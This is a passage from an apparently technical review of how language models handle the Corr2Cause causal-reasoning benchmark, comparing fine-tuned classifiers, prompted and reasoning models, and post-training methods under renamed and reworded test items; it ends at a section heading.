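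When ρ is low, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but the model may still succeed. RoBERTa-Large MNLI still had an F1 of 68 after renaming. The theorem assumes a very wide one-layer transformer that starts with random weights and has only its last layer trained. RoBERTa, by contrast, was pretrained on all kinds of text containing the letters U to Z. Pretraining seems to help with such tasks. In one of Boix-Adserà and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained GPT-2 handled new symbols better than one that started from random weights.

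The theorem also covers only patterns that occur in training. For Corr2Cause, it would at best guarantee correct answers to renamed copies of training items. The test set also has new premises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the analysis to classification, which is closer to a yes/no task like Corr2Cause. They show that ρ is too coarse a measure because it also matters which training examples share names. When the task is to tell "same" from "different" with six symbols, two "same" examples share a symbol 17% of the time, a "same" and a "different" example 33%, and two "different" examples 60%. Their theorem compares the real classifier with an ideal one that depends only on the pattern. The real classifier gives the right answer on new names if the overlaps shift its score by less than the ideal classifier's margin.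 In Corr2Cause, any two items share at least the names A and B, so there is little reason to expect the shift to be small.

These theorems are about how often names recur. The effect of a fixed order of names is easier to see in an experiment from *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026). They trained small transformers on 800,000 logical formulas. Given a formula, the model had to name variables and assign them "true" or "false" so that the formula came out true. For a second training set, they renamed the variables so that their names always first appeared in the same order in the answer, without changing the logic of the problems.

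| Names in training | Model | Correct answers (%) | Consistency under renaming, 3 names (%) | Consistency under renaming, 5 names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary transformer | 95.62 | 95.70 | 76.02 |
| Fixed order | Ordinary transformer | 41.57 | 14.96 | 10.65 |
| Fixed order | Ordinary, with random renaming during training | 93.85 | 99.56 | 93.23 |
| Fixed order | Symbol-invariant transformer | 98.03 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

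A fixed order alone cut accuracy by more than half, and random renaming during training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. On a second task, which used formulas about events over time, accuracy fell from 98% to 34% and recovered to 98%.

Işık and Li's experiment is the best available evidence that the way Corr2Cause assigns its letters could do serious harm. Unlike the renaming test, it doesn't involve unfamiliar names, so the order alone must be responsible. But the effect may be smaller in Corr2Cause. Işık and Li's models had to write the names in their answers, so they could easily learn to always start with the same one, while a Corr2Cause model only answers "yes" or "no". Their models also had no pretraining.

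The symbol-invariant transformer in the last row makes one copy of the input for each name. In each copy, that name gets one marker and all the other names share another. The same weights process every copy, so renaming only changes the order of the copies, and the answer provably stays the same. When Işık and Li cut the training set to a tenth, the model's answers were still perfectly consistent under renaming, but only 70% were correct. A model can therefore be robust to renaming without having learned the method. In Corr2Cause, this design would remove the alphabetical cue, but the model could still use the order in which the premise mentions the variables, because it receives the position of each word.

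The consistency measure wouldn't suit Corr2Cause. It counts how many different answers a model gives across all renamings of a problem, after undoing the renaming. A model that answers yes or no can give at most two different answers, so its score over the 720 arrangements of six letters could never fall below 99.8%, even if the model changed its answer half the time.

### Exact solutions that fail on unfamiliar input

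*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "shortcut" in a different sense. Liu and colleagues study automata, simple machines that change state with each symbol they read. For example, a light with a toggle switch flips at each 1 and stays as it is at each 0, and the task is to track whether it is on. The obvious method takes one step per symbol. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than there are steps, even if it is always right.

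Such solutions always exist for automata with finitely many states. A network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 100 steps take seven rounds instead of 100. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. The light needs only one layer, which counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Memorization can't explain this, because training used at most a million sequences and the number of possible ones is far larger.

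The solutions were still brittle. For the light, accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from the 50% used in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, made no errors in either case. Liu and colleagues think the transformer learned to count the 1s and then to recognise which totals are odd. This method would work if the model learned every total, but a million random sequences of 100 symbols will probably never include one with more than 75 1s, so the model has no chance to learn whether 76 is odd.

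This complicates the question of whether a model fine-tuned on Corr2Cause carries out the PC algorithm or relies on cues. With at most six variables, a network could work out the edges and directions in parallel and answer every item correctly without following the algorithm's steps. It could then fail on seven variables for the same reason that the counting model fails on 76. But this kind of brittleness concerns larger systems, so it doesn't by itself explain the failures after renaming, which leaves the size and structure of every problem unchanged.

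The training also differed in that Liu and colleagues' models usually received the correct state after every symbol, while the Corr2Cause models received only the final answer. When they hid most of the intermediate states for one of the harder automata, Liu and colleagues found that the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while the recurrent network still did well.

### Models that learned a general procedure

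Some transformers learn rules that go beyond the patterns in their training data. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task in which copying the answer of the most similar training case always fails. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray hid the result of one of the eight possible combinations throughout training. Changing any one cell reverses the result, so the combinations most like the hidden one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must get the hidden result wrong.

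A two-layer transformer could still find the hidden result, because it had to predict four steps ahead and a wrong value in one step causes visible errors in the next. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data, but 47 of 60 runs succeeded with 220 passes on combinations that had mostly failed before. On a related rule, all ten runs succeeded when the model learned from several steps at once, and none did when it predicted a single step.

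In Corr2Cause too, premises that differ by one edge can have different answers. Gray's result shows that a transformer isn't limited to copying from the nearest training premise, but the result depended on a training signal that passed through intermediate steps. In a second task, on chains of two operations, replacing the symbols for the operations with arbitrary letters did little harm, while training on final answers alone roughly halved accuracy. Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause with only labels resembles training on final answers alone.

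In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked a model as it shifted from relying on a cue to using a procedure. They trained it on 450,000 short programs with lines such as "a = 4", "b = a" and "c = b", mixed with irrelevant lines, and asked it for the value of one variable, which can take up to four steps to find.

After about 1,200 updates, accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the number in the first or second line. This shortcut often works because longer chains tend to start in those lines. Accuracy stayed near 56% for thousands of updates and then climbed above 99.9%. A researcher who stopped training at update 14,000 would have concluded that the model could only learn the shortcut.

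Wu and colleagues studied how the final model worked with activation patching, replacing its internal states with states from a program that had a different starting number. The value moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers, as a step-by-step method would require. But when the answer was in the first line, the model still used its early cue. A model can therefore reach almost perfect accuracy by combining a procedure with a cue, so tests should include cases where the cue gives the wrong answer. The Corr2Cause models might also combine the two, but Jin and colleagues did not publish the models' accuracy during training or an analysis of their internal states.

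Wu and colleagues' programs used all 26 letters, and no letter had a particular role. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went further and changed the meaning of every symbol from one sequence to the next. The model had to work out from examples how the symbols combine in mathematical systems called groups, such as addition on a clock face. It reached near-perfect accuracy and could handle groups absent from training. Todd and colleagues identified three mechanisms in their models. One copies the answer from an example with the same two symbols in reverse order, another recognises the element that leaves all others unchanged when combined with them, and the third rules out answers by tracking which symbols belong to the group. The models had therefore learned several symbolic rules, each useful for some of the questions.

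*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* reports the experiment closest in subject to Corr2Cause. It also trained a small transformer from scratch, on answers alone. The premises list the arrows of a causal graph, and the model had to judge whether one variable causes another, directly or through others. The 175,000 training problems used random names of one to three characters and chains of three to six variables, some with reversed arrows. On a test that combined shuffled sentences, reversed arrows and longer chains, the best version was right every time with three variables and 76% of the time with nine. A version trained only on chains without reversed arrows scored 78% with three variables and 61% with nine. On branching graphs, which were absent from training, the best version's accuracy fell from 88% with five variables to 68% with twelve.

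The researchers also trained such a model to judge d-separation, the rule that connects graphs to independences. On branching graphs, its accuracy was 70% with five variables but only 52% with twelve, which is hardly better than guessing. Training on varied names was not enough to teach it a rule that works for graphs of any size and shape. Corr2Cause is harder because its premises don't list the arrows, so the model has to infer them from the independences.

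## Models that answer without training on the task

Models not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause are a useful comparison because they can't have learned its templates or letter order from fine-tuning. In 2023, such models could hardly do the task, so there was little to compare. GPT-4 accepted 48% of the valid claims and 32% of the invalid ones, as calculated from its published percentages. Scores have risen a lot since then, as researchers put the steps of the PC algorithm into their prompts and newer models began to write long reasoning before answering.

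### Eight fixed questions

PC-SubQ, which Sgouritsa and colleagues introduced in December 2024, splits the PC algorithm into eight questions and puts them to the model one at a time:

1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Delete the edges between variables that the premise describes as independent.
3. List every path of two edges.
4. Keep the paths whose end points have no edge between them.
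5. Of these, find the ones whose middle variable never helps to separate the ends, and point both edges at it.
6. Copy these arrows into the graph.
7. Direct further edges where this avoids creating a new collider.
8. Judge the hypothesis from the finished graph.

Each question comes with worked examples, one to four for most questions and eleven for the last. The model receives the earlier answers it needs but not the reasoning behind them. Each question takes two calls to the model, so one test item takes 16 calls.

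Sgouritsa and colleagues tried this on five models, and all five had a higher F1 than with any standard prompt. The F1 of Google's PaLM 2 rose from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64. Its accuracy was close to 100% for systems of two to four variables and lower for five and six. The accuracy on the smaller systems means little, because at most 6 of those 246 test items are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right on nearly 98% of them.

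The instructions probably lowered PaLM 2's score. Question 7 leaves out the rule against cycles, which is needed for the five-variable test item in the first section, so a model that followed all eight questions perfectly would still get that item wrong. The worked examples for indirect causes also check for only one variable between cause and effect, so they would miss longer chains.

Jin and colleagues changed the test items without retraining the model. Sgouritsa and colleagues report that the method is robust to renaming and rewording, but they kept the test items the same and changed the letters or phrases in the prompt's questions and worked examples. PaLM 2's score didn't fall when the examples used Z, Y and X, and fell slightly when they used different phrases.

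This shows that the model could apply a method demonstrated with one set of variable names to a problem that used another. It is also evidence that the model wasn't just copying the direction of the arrows from the examples. The arrows run forward through the alphabet in the original examples and the test items, but backward in the renamed examples, so a model that copied their direction should have done much worse with the renamed examples. However, every test item still had its variables in the usual order, so the experiment doesn't show how PaLM 2 would handle renamed items.

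In the rewording part, the "original" worked examples use phrases such as "A directly affects B", which Jin and colleagues list as paraphrases, and the "paraphrased" examples use Jin and colleagues' original templates. Sgouritsa and colleagues also group their test results by phrases such as "directly affect", so their test file apparently used the paraphrased wording throughout. If so, PaLM 2's 64 is a score on reworded claims.

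### Reasoning models and separate stages

In July 2025, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They first used a single prompt that named the steps of the PC algorithm. They then used four prompts, one each for finding the edges, identifying the colliders, directing the remaining edges and judging the hypothesis. A small program converted each answer into a standard format for the next prompt.

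| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, four stages | Edges | Colliders | Remaining directions | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 48.56 | 65.33 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The last four columns give the F1 at each stage on a scale from 0 to 1. (For the 70B version, the paper doesn't explain why the final stage score differs from the overall score of 65.33.)

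With a single prompt, o3-mini found 113 of the 180 valid claims and wrongly accepted 48 invalid ones. With four stages, it found 140 and wrongly accepted 14. Some of the improvement may come from more computation, since o3-mini's average rose from about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens per item, and DeepSeek-R1's from 8,000 to more than 25,000.

The two stronger models recovered the edges and colliders almost perfectly, but their scores fell in the later stages. The drop from 0.95 to 0.84 for o3-mini could come from errors in the graph rather than in judging hypotheses. The stages before the last produce parts of a graph, while the last is scored on claims, and one wrong arrow can lead to wrong answers on several claims. The scores for the first three stages rest on only 21 different premises, because those stages don't use the hypothesis.

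Untrained models can be sensitive to surface features too. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar looked at about 100 items on which Llama 3.3-70B, a model without reasoning training, had made at least one mistake about the edges. The premise contained an average of 4.13 independence statements for each pair the model classified correctly, but 2.86 for each pair it got wrong. One such statement is enough to delete an edge, so repetition shouldn't matter. The sample isn't representative, because they selected items on which the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 had made no mistakes about the edges.

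Neither o3-mini nor DeepSeek-R1 took the renamed or reworded tests, so their scores show only how well they did on the original items.

### Writing down the graph first

In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had a model write the premise as a graph in a fixed format before it answered. Qwen3-32B's F1 rose from 32.71 to 48.26, while its accuracy stayed at about 78%. The paper's percentages imply that the number of valid claims found rose from 61 to 118 and that false positives (wrong "yes" answers) rose from 132 to 191, although the paper says false positives fell. The model became better at distinguishing valid claims from invalid ones, since its acceptance rate nearly doubled for valid claims and rose by less than half for invalid ones. The paper also says that the method withstands renaming and rewording, but gives no figures for either.

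The starting score of about 33 seems typical of open models from 2025 without special instructions. Dai and colleagues report 32.3 for Qwen3-4B, 33.0 for Qwen3-8B, 34.5 for Qwen3-32B and 33.3 for Olmo3.1-32B. Qwen3-32B is eight times the size of Qwen3-4B but scored only 2.2 points higher.

In their 2026 follow-up, Sun and colleagues gave the models full instructions for the PC algorithm and had them write the CPDAG, the graph that shows which directions the premise determines. They then gave the graph back to the models, with the premise still visible, and asked them to judge the hypothesis. The comparison prompt also described the algorithm but asked for an answer straight away.

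| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, graph first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.18 | 59.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, mean of three runs | 77.48 | 86.48 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.92 | 85.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.38 | 87.39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.39 | 88.58 |

The highest of these, 88.58, appears to be the best published F1 for a model without training on the task. For the newer gpt-5.6-terra, Sun and colleagues report only accuracy, which was about 91%. That figure counts as errors the 64 items that never reached the second step. On the rest, the model was right about 96% of the time, similar to GPT-5.4-mini. No one appears to have published scores for the largest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

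The single prompt wrongly instructed the model to treat any variable between two unconnected neighbours as a collider, without checking whether that variable separates them. This mistake could have made the graph-first method look better than it is. However, Qwen3.6-27B scored 74.53 with a corrected single prompt that didn't require it to write down a graph, slightly less than with the faulty one. The correction probably didn't help because the model had already learned the rule.

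An extra step alone didn't help either. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote its analysis as ordinary prose and then answered in a second step, its F1 was 67.55, compared with 73.01 for the single prompt in the same set of runs. Its wrong "yes" answers rose from 27 to 71. (This prose version used the faulty collider rule too.)

The instructions made the largest difference. Without a description of the PC algorithm, the graph-first method scored only 36.21 on Qwen3.5-27B. The high scores of recent models therefore show that they can carry out a procedure they are given, but are weaker evidence that they would choose the right one on their own.

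### The ranking reverses on the altered tests

RoBERTa-Large MNLI is far smaller than these models but has a higher F1 than any of them on the original test. It beats the four-stage version of o3-mini by 11 points and the best 2026 result by six. The ranking of the models changes completely on the other two tests.

| Model and method | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI, fine-tuned | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
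| Qwen3.5-27B, single prompt | 73.01 | 75.43 | 72.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, graph first | 86.36 | 84.21 | 82.79 |

Qwen3.5-27B's changes of up to four points could be noise, because its single-prompt score on the original test ranged from 74.56 to 80.95 over three other runs that differed only in the random seed. Renaming also had little effect on the accuracy of its graphs, which exactly matched the correct CPDAG for 75.9% of the original items and 74.4% of the renamed ones.

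A higher score on the original test therefore doesn't show that a model is better at inferring causes. The letter-order rule described earlier would score about 61, only a little less than PaLM 2 with PC-SubQ or o3-mini with one prompt, even though it doesn't determine the direction of any arrow. A fine-tuned classifier can score higher than a model that reasons well but sometimes makes a mistake in a long derivation.

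RoBERTa-Large MNLI may have scored higher than correct reasoning would. The checking program in *CaDO* disagreed with 2.9% of the official development and test labels. If the test set alone had the same error rate, a perfect reasoner would score 97.1% on it, below RoBERTa's 98.35%, and RoBERTa would have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. But the test set's error rate may be lower. In one full run, Qwen3.5-27B produced 945 valid CPDAGs, and the official labels agreed with 98.4% of them.

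A general method should also work on larger systems. Sun and colleagues built problems with seven and eight variables, beyond the limit of Corr2Cause. On 300 problems about random seven-variable graphs, where half the claims were valid, Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.87 with the graph-first method. It scored 88.73 on a second set of seven-variable problems and 60.00 on eight-variable problems, where only 20 of 168 claims were valid. With a single prompt, it scored 28.42, 15.38 and 9.30 on the same three sets, each lower than it would have scored by always answering "yes". The model can extend the method to larger systems, but apparently only when it writes down the graph.

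### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. The model could choose an answer based on some cue and then write a plausible derivation. Its explanation would then be weak evidence of how it solved the problem.

PC-SubQ limits this possibility because its last question includes the hypothesis and the graph that the model wrote earlier, but not the premise. Information from the premise can therefore affect the answer only through the graph. The model could still misread or ignore the graph, but it can't go back to the premise for cues such as the number of independence sentences.

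Sun and colleagues tested the same point by swapping graphs. They hid the premise from Qwen3.5-27B and gave it either the correct graph or a different valid one in which the hypothesis had the opposite truth value. Swapping the graph changed the answer in 173 of 192 cases (90.1%). Listing the correct graph's edges in another order changed it in two cases.

When the premise was visible, as in normal use, the swapped graph changed the answer in only 28.1% of cases. Scrambling the edges and their directions but keeping the premise lowered F1 from 86.36 to 74.32, about the score the model gets with a single prompt. The model seems able to go back to the premise when the graph looks wrong. Hiding the premise but keeping the model's own graph intact lowered the score by only 3.8 points, so the graph usually contains nearly everything the model needs.

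These experiments test how the model uses a finished graph. They don't test whether the long reasoning before the graph helps, and the evidence on that is mixed. Turning that reasoning off lowered Qwen3.5-27B's F1 from 86.36 to 71.95 but raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 59.56 to 64.46. A setting that forced GPT-5.4-mini to produce the graph in a prescribed way also cut its reasoning on six-variable items from about 5,000 tokens to 800. More than half of its graphs then had no arrows, and its F1 was 74.7 instead of 88.6. The reasoning seems to help at least the stronger models produce the graph, although this doesn't show that every written step matters.

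The comparison with fine-tuned models doesn't depend on settling this, because it rests only on the models' answers.

### Whether the models have seen the test

Corr2Cause and its answers have been public since 2023. TensorFlow's catalogue offers version 1 for download, and Jin and colleagues also released the renamed and reworded tests. They considered the test safe for the models of that time and recommended it only for models that had not seen the dataset. There is no such assurance for models from 2025 and 2026. If their pretraining data included the training items, they could have learned the same cues as the fine-tuned models, which would make comparing them with those models less reliable.

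Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the best scores. A model that had memorized the answers could score well without instructions on the PC algorithm, but Qwen3.5-27B scored only 36 without them. PC-SubQ's last prompt doesn't contain the premise, so the model couldn't match the test item to a memorized one at that point. And the seven- and eight-variable problems can't have come from Corr2Cause.

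Results on larger problems cast some doubt on the single-prompt scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 69 and 76 on six-variable test items with a single prompt, but 28 and 15 on the two sets of seven-variable problems. The drop could come from length, since a seven-variable premise can be about twice as long, or from some familiarity with the smaller systems. Similar scores on the renamed and reworded tests don't rule out familiarity, because those tests are public too.

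Corr2Cause already covers every six-variable equivalence class, so the best available check is to shuffle the letters and sentences of existing premises rather than write new problems of that size. Shuffling would also test whether untrained models are biased toward arrows from earlier to later variables, which they could have learned from ordinary text, where "A causes B" is far more common than "B causes A". Qwen3.5-27B's score on the renamed test suggests that it doesn't rely on alphabetical order, but it might still rely on the order in which variables are mentioned.

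## Training on reasoning steps, varied wording and rewards

Jin and colleagues trained their models on yes/no labels alone, with six hypothesis templates and six letters, and did not let them write out their reasoning. Any of these conditions could explain the drops in performance on the reworded and renamed tests. Any fine-tuning on a narrow task may also make models brittle. Testing these explanations would require fine-tuning the same model in several ways and comparing the results on the same altered tests.

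As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that retrains a model on Corr2Cause items with shuffled letters or varied wording, with the steps of the PC algorithm as the text to learn, or with reinforcement learning. Sgouritsa and colleagues and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar put the steps into prompts without changing the models' weights. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) comes a little closer, because it fine-tunes a model on the output of LiNGAM, another algorithm for finding causes. But its training data are numbers for 300 pairs of variables, and LiNGAM infers the direction of causation from the shape of the data's distribution, not from independences.

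The best evidence therefore comes from four studies of related tasks. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, varied the names in the questions and whether the model learned reasoning steps. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared five training methods on a dataset they call CauGym. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared rewards for correct answers with ordinary supervised training. Dai and colleagues, whose training set is called UniCo, varied the type and form of the questions. (Training on basic causal rules, or axioms, is a further approach.)

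| Study | What differed in training | Change tested | Causal graph supplied in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Ji | Names; answers with or without reasoning | Swapped or meaningless names | Yes, in one of two datasets |
| Dai and colleagues | Training data | Other datasets, including Corr2Cause | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Training method | Rephrased questions, missing hints | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Training method, model size | Type and size of problem | Yes |

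Most of these tasks give the causal graph in the question, whereas Corr2Cause requires the model to infer it. The studies can therefore show how a training method affects shortcuts in general, but not whether it would teach a model the PC algorithm.

### Changing the names and adding reasoning steps

Gui and Ji ran the experiment that best separates two of the possible causes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on two datasets: CLadder, the causal questions discussed earlier, and PrOntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model learned to output only the answer in one condition and to write out the reasoning first in another. They also trained it both on questions with the original names and on questions in which capital letters replaced events such as "husbands set the alarm". GPT-4o-mini found the events, and each question got its own random assignment of letters.

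The tests used ordinary questions, questions with the events swapped so that they contradict common sense, and questions with random strings as names. The table gives percent accuracy after training on 90% of the data.

| Names | Learned output | PrOntoQA: ordinary | Swapped | Random strings | CLadder: ordinary | Swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Answer only | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
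| Original | Reasoning and answer | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| Letters | Answer only | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 87.6 | 89.4 | 80.8 |
| Letters | Reasoning and answer | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

Training on the original names and answers alone gave the same pattern on PrOntoQA as on Corr2Cause. The model answered every familiar question correctly but did only slightly better than guessing on the swapped ones. More data didn't help, since a model trained on 100 examples had already scored 61.5% on the swapped questions. With letters, the same model and the same kind of fine-tuning reached 91.5%, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause this failure.

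On PrOntoQA, replacing names with letters helped more than adding reasoning steps. On CLadder, the letters made little difference, while reasoning steps added between five and nine points when the names were kept. This is probably because the model tends to answer PrOntoQA questions from what it knows about the words, while CLadder requires calculations that are hard to do without writing out the steps.

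The results with letters are limited because Gui and Ji converted the test questions to random letters too, so the model never had to deal with the swapped events or the random strings. If one did the same with Corr2Cause, the renamed items would look just like the original ones after conversion, and the renaming test would no longer test anything. Converting names may be a good way to build a reliable system, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to treat names as interchangeable. The comparison between answers and reasoning steps on the original names doesn't have this problem, and it shows a gain of 16 points on the swapped PrOntoQA questions, although the model still scored 26 points lower on them than on ordinary ones.

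The conversion can also lower scores on ordinary questions. Gui and Ji put the loss at no more than three points, which is correct for the full training set, but with 100 examples, accuracy on ordinary PrOntoQA questions fell from 99.8% to 89.0% when the model was trained only on answers. Some of that loss may be desirable, because the model can't use the meaning of the words to answer when they are replaced with letters.

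In Corr2Cause, naming the variables with random letters would remove the alphabetical cue, but the order of mention and the six fixed hypothesis templates would remain.

### Varying the form of the question

Dai and colleagues varied much more than the names. UniCo has 66,603 training questions of 18 types, most of which ask for a probability or the size of an effect. The questions are written as lists of arrows and probabilities, as Python programs, or as stories based on news articles and other texts. Even the symbolic questions vary in wording, with three ways to describe the graph and three ways to phrase the question.

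Unlike Corr2Cause, UniCo also shuffles the variable labels after generating each graph, so that a model can't tell the direction of an arrow from the numbering. Lu and colleagues do the same in their dataset.

Dai and colleagues also filtered out some questions that had an easier solution than the intended one. For example, when nothing confounds two variables, the effect of an intervention is just the difference between two observed probabilities. Of the randomly generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals, 57.9% had such a shortcut, and the filter reduced the share to 37.9%. The benefit was small, as a model trained on the same number of questions without this filter scored 1.7 points lower on UniCo's test.

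The training targets contain reasoning steps. Three larger models each answered every question twice, and Dai and colleagues randomly picked one of the responses with a correct answer. If all six attempts failed, they kept a wrong one, so the model also learned from some faulty solutions.

Dai and colleagues used Corr2Cause only for testing, and the table gives F1 on its original items. The other two training sets are CauGym and CDCR, which consists of CLadder questions with added steps for constructing the graph. The number of weight updates was the same for all three training sets.

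| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 33.0 | 22.4 |
| CDCR | 31.8 | 40.1 | 24.2 |
| CauGym | 39.4 | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| UniCo | 47.7 | 42.5 | 35.4 |

Training on UniCo raised F1 on Corr2Cause by 9 to 15 points. This gain can't come from learning Corr2Cause's templates or letter order during fine-tuning, so it is better evidence of causal reasoning than a similar gain from training on Corr2Cause itself. It may come from 1,500 UniCo questions about whether two variables in a given graph are independent. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on such questions rose from 51% to 82%. Answering them requires d-separation, which Corr2Cause uses in reverse, to go from independencies to graphs. Dai and colleagues didn't check whether these questions were responsible for the gain.

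The scores are still well below the roughly 61 that the letter-order rule would get. Dai and colleagues also didn't use the reworded or renamed items, so their results show that some skill transfers to Corr2Cause, but not whether it withstands those changes.

Their experiments on variety used UniCo's own test questions and fixed the number of training examples at 5,000. When Qwen3-4B trained on only one form of question, its accuracy rose by 20.4 points on that form but by 7.6 points on the other two. Training on a mixture raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average, while models trained on a single form or a single type of causal question gained 19.2 points even on the questions they had specialised in.

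This makes it plausible that training on several phrasings of each Corr2Cause hypothesis would improve results on the rewording test. But the training mixture included all three forms used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do on a fourth. A fair version of the experiment for Corr2Cause would have to test on some phrasings left out of training.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the written steps influence the answer. On medical, legal and table questions, they inserted altered reasoning and checked whether the model followed it consistently. Qwen3-4B did so in 31% of the medical cases before training on UniCo and 95% afterwards. The rate rose less on legal and table questions, by 12 and 15 points.

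### Rewards and rephrased questions

Supervised training shows a model what to write. In *online reinforcement learning*, the model instead writes several solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The only outside information is whether the answer is right, much as in label-only fine-tuning, but the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so training can improve the reasoning too.

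Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions that give a causal graph and some probabilities and ask for the size of an effect. They built all their main models from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which they first gave a brief round of supervised training. Further supervised training used 3,500 written solutions. Two preference methods, DPO and KTO, trained the model to favour good solutions over bad ones from a fixed collection. Two online methods, PPO and GRPO, rewarded it for correct answers and for following the required format.

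The training questions had varied names, including random four-letter strings, but only one template for each of the seven types of effect, so a model could overfit to the exact wording, as in Corr2Cause. A larger DeepSeek model rewrote each question for the rephrased test. A second test also left out the sentence that names the effect to calculate, because that sentence indicates which formula to use. A third test kept only questions that require adjusting for a confounder. The table gives percent accuracy, with some figures calculated from the published averages and differences.

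| Training | Original | Rephrased | Rephrased, effect not named | Adjustment required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief initial training only | 51.0 | 47.0 | 33.9 | 39.2 |
| Supervised | 70.2 | 62.2 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
| Preference methods (average) | 54.9 | 48.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| Online methods (average) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 83.6 |

The online methods still averaged 85.7% on the rephrased questions, far more than the others. But rephrasing lowered their average by 7.1 points, almost as much as the 8.0 points the supervised model lost. Their advantage on this test comes mostly from scoring much higher on the original questions.

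Results for four other models support this reading. The table shows how many points each gained or lost when the questions were rephrased.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.2 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +8.0 | −10.3 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +4.3 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +6.3 | −2.2 | −8.1 |

All four models did better on the rephrased questions than on the originals before training, but worse after training with either of Chen and colleagues' two methods. The models had apparently adapted to the original wording. The losses are much smaller than the 39 points that RoBERTa-Large MNLI lost on the Corr2Cause rewording test, but training with rewards didn't prevent them.

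However, rephrasing may have changed the questions' meaning as well as their wording. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the outcome has a probability of 43.6% when traffic congestion is low and 5.1% when it is high. The original question is whether the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The official answer is "yes", although in plain English the answer is "no". The rephrased question is whether the probability would have been reduced, which makes "yes" correct.

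If this happened often, the rewriting repaired faulty questions, which would explain why untrained models scored higher on the rewritten questions. It would also fit the low scores of strong untrained models on this type of effect. OpenAI's o3 answered 84% of questions about average effects correctly but only 30% of this type, while the GRPO model scored 90%. Training may have taught the models an unusual convention, and some of the drop in accuracy after rephrasing could be because the models applied it where it no longer fit. The loosely paraphrased hypotheses in Corr2Cause raise a similar problem.

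Supervised and online training differ most clearly when the question no longer names the effect. The supervised model lost 30.7 points and the online ones lost 3.2. The four other models lost between 15 and 25 points after supervised training and between 2 and 8 after GRPO. Supervised training seems to have taught the models to look up a formula by its name, even though the solutions they learned from included the reasoning. Training on written steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns to choose the right method itself.

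Chen and colleagues also trained a GRPO model only on questions with meaningful names. It scored 89.1% on the original questions and 76.0% on the rephrased ones, a loss of 13 points compared with 7 for the online methods with varied names. On rephrased questions that didn't name the effect, it scored only 52.7%. Training on varied names thus seems to have helped with changes in wording too. But leaving out the random strings may also have made the training set smaller. The 52.7% is weaker evidence because that test appears sensitive to other details of training. Removing the reward for the reasoning format barely changed the scores on the original and rephrased questions, but the model scored only 65.1% when the effect wasn't named.

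### When rewards work better than supervised training

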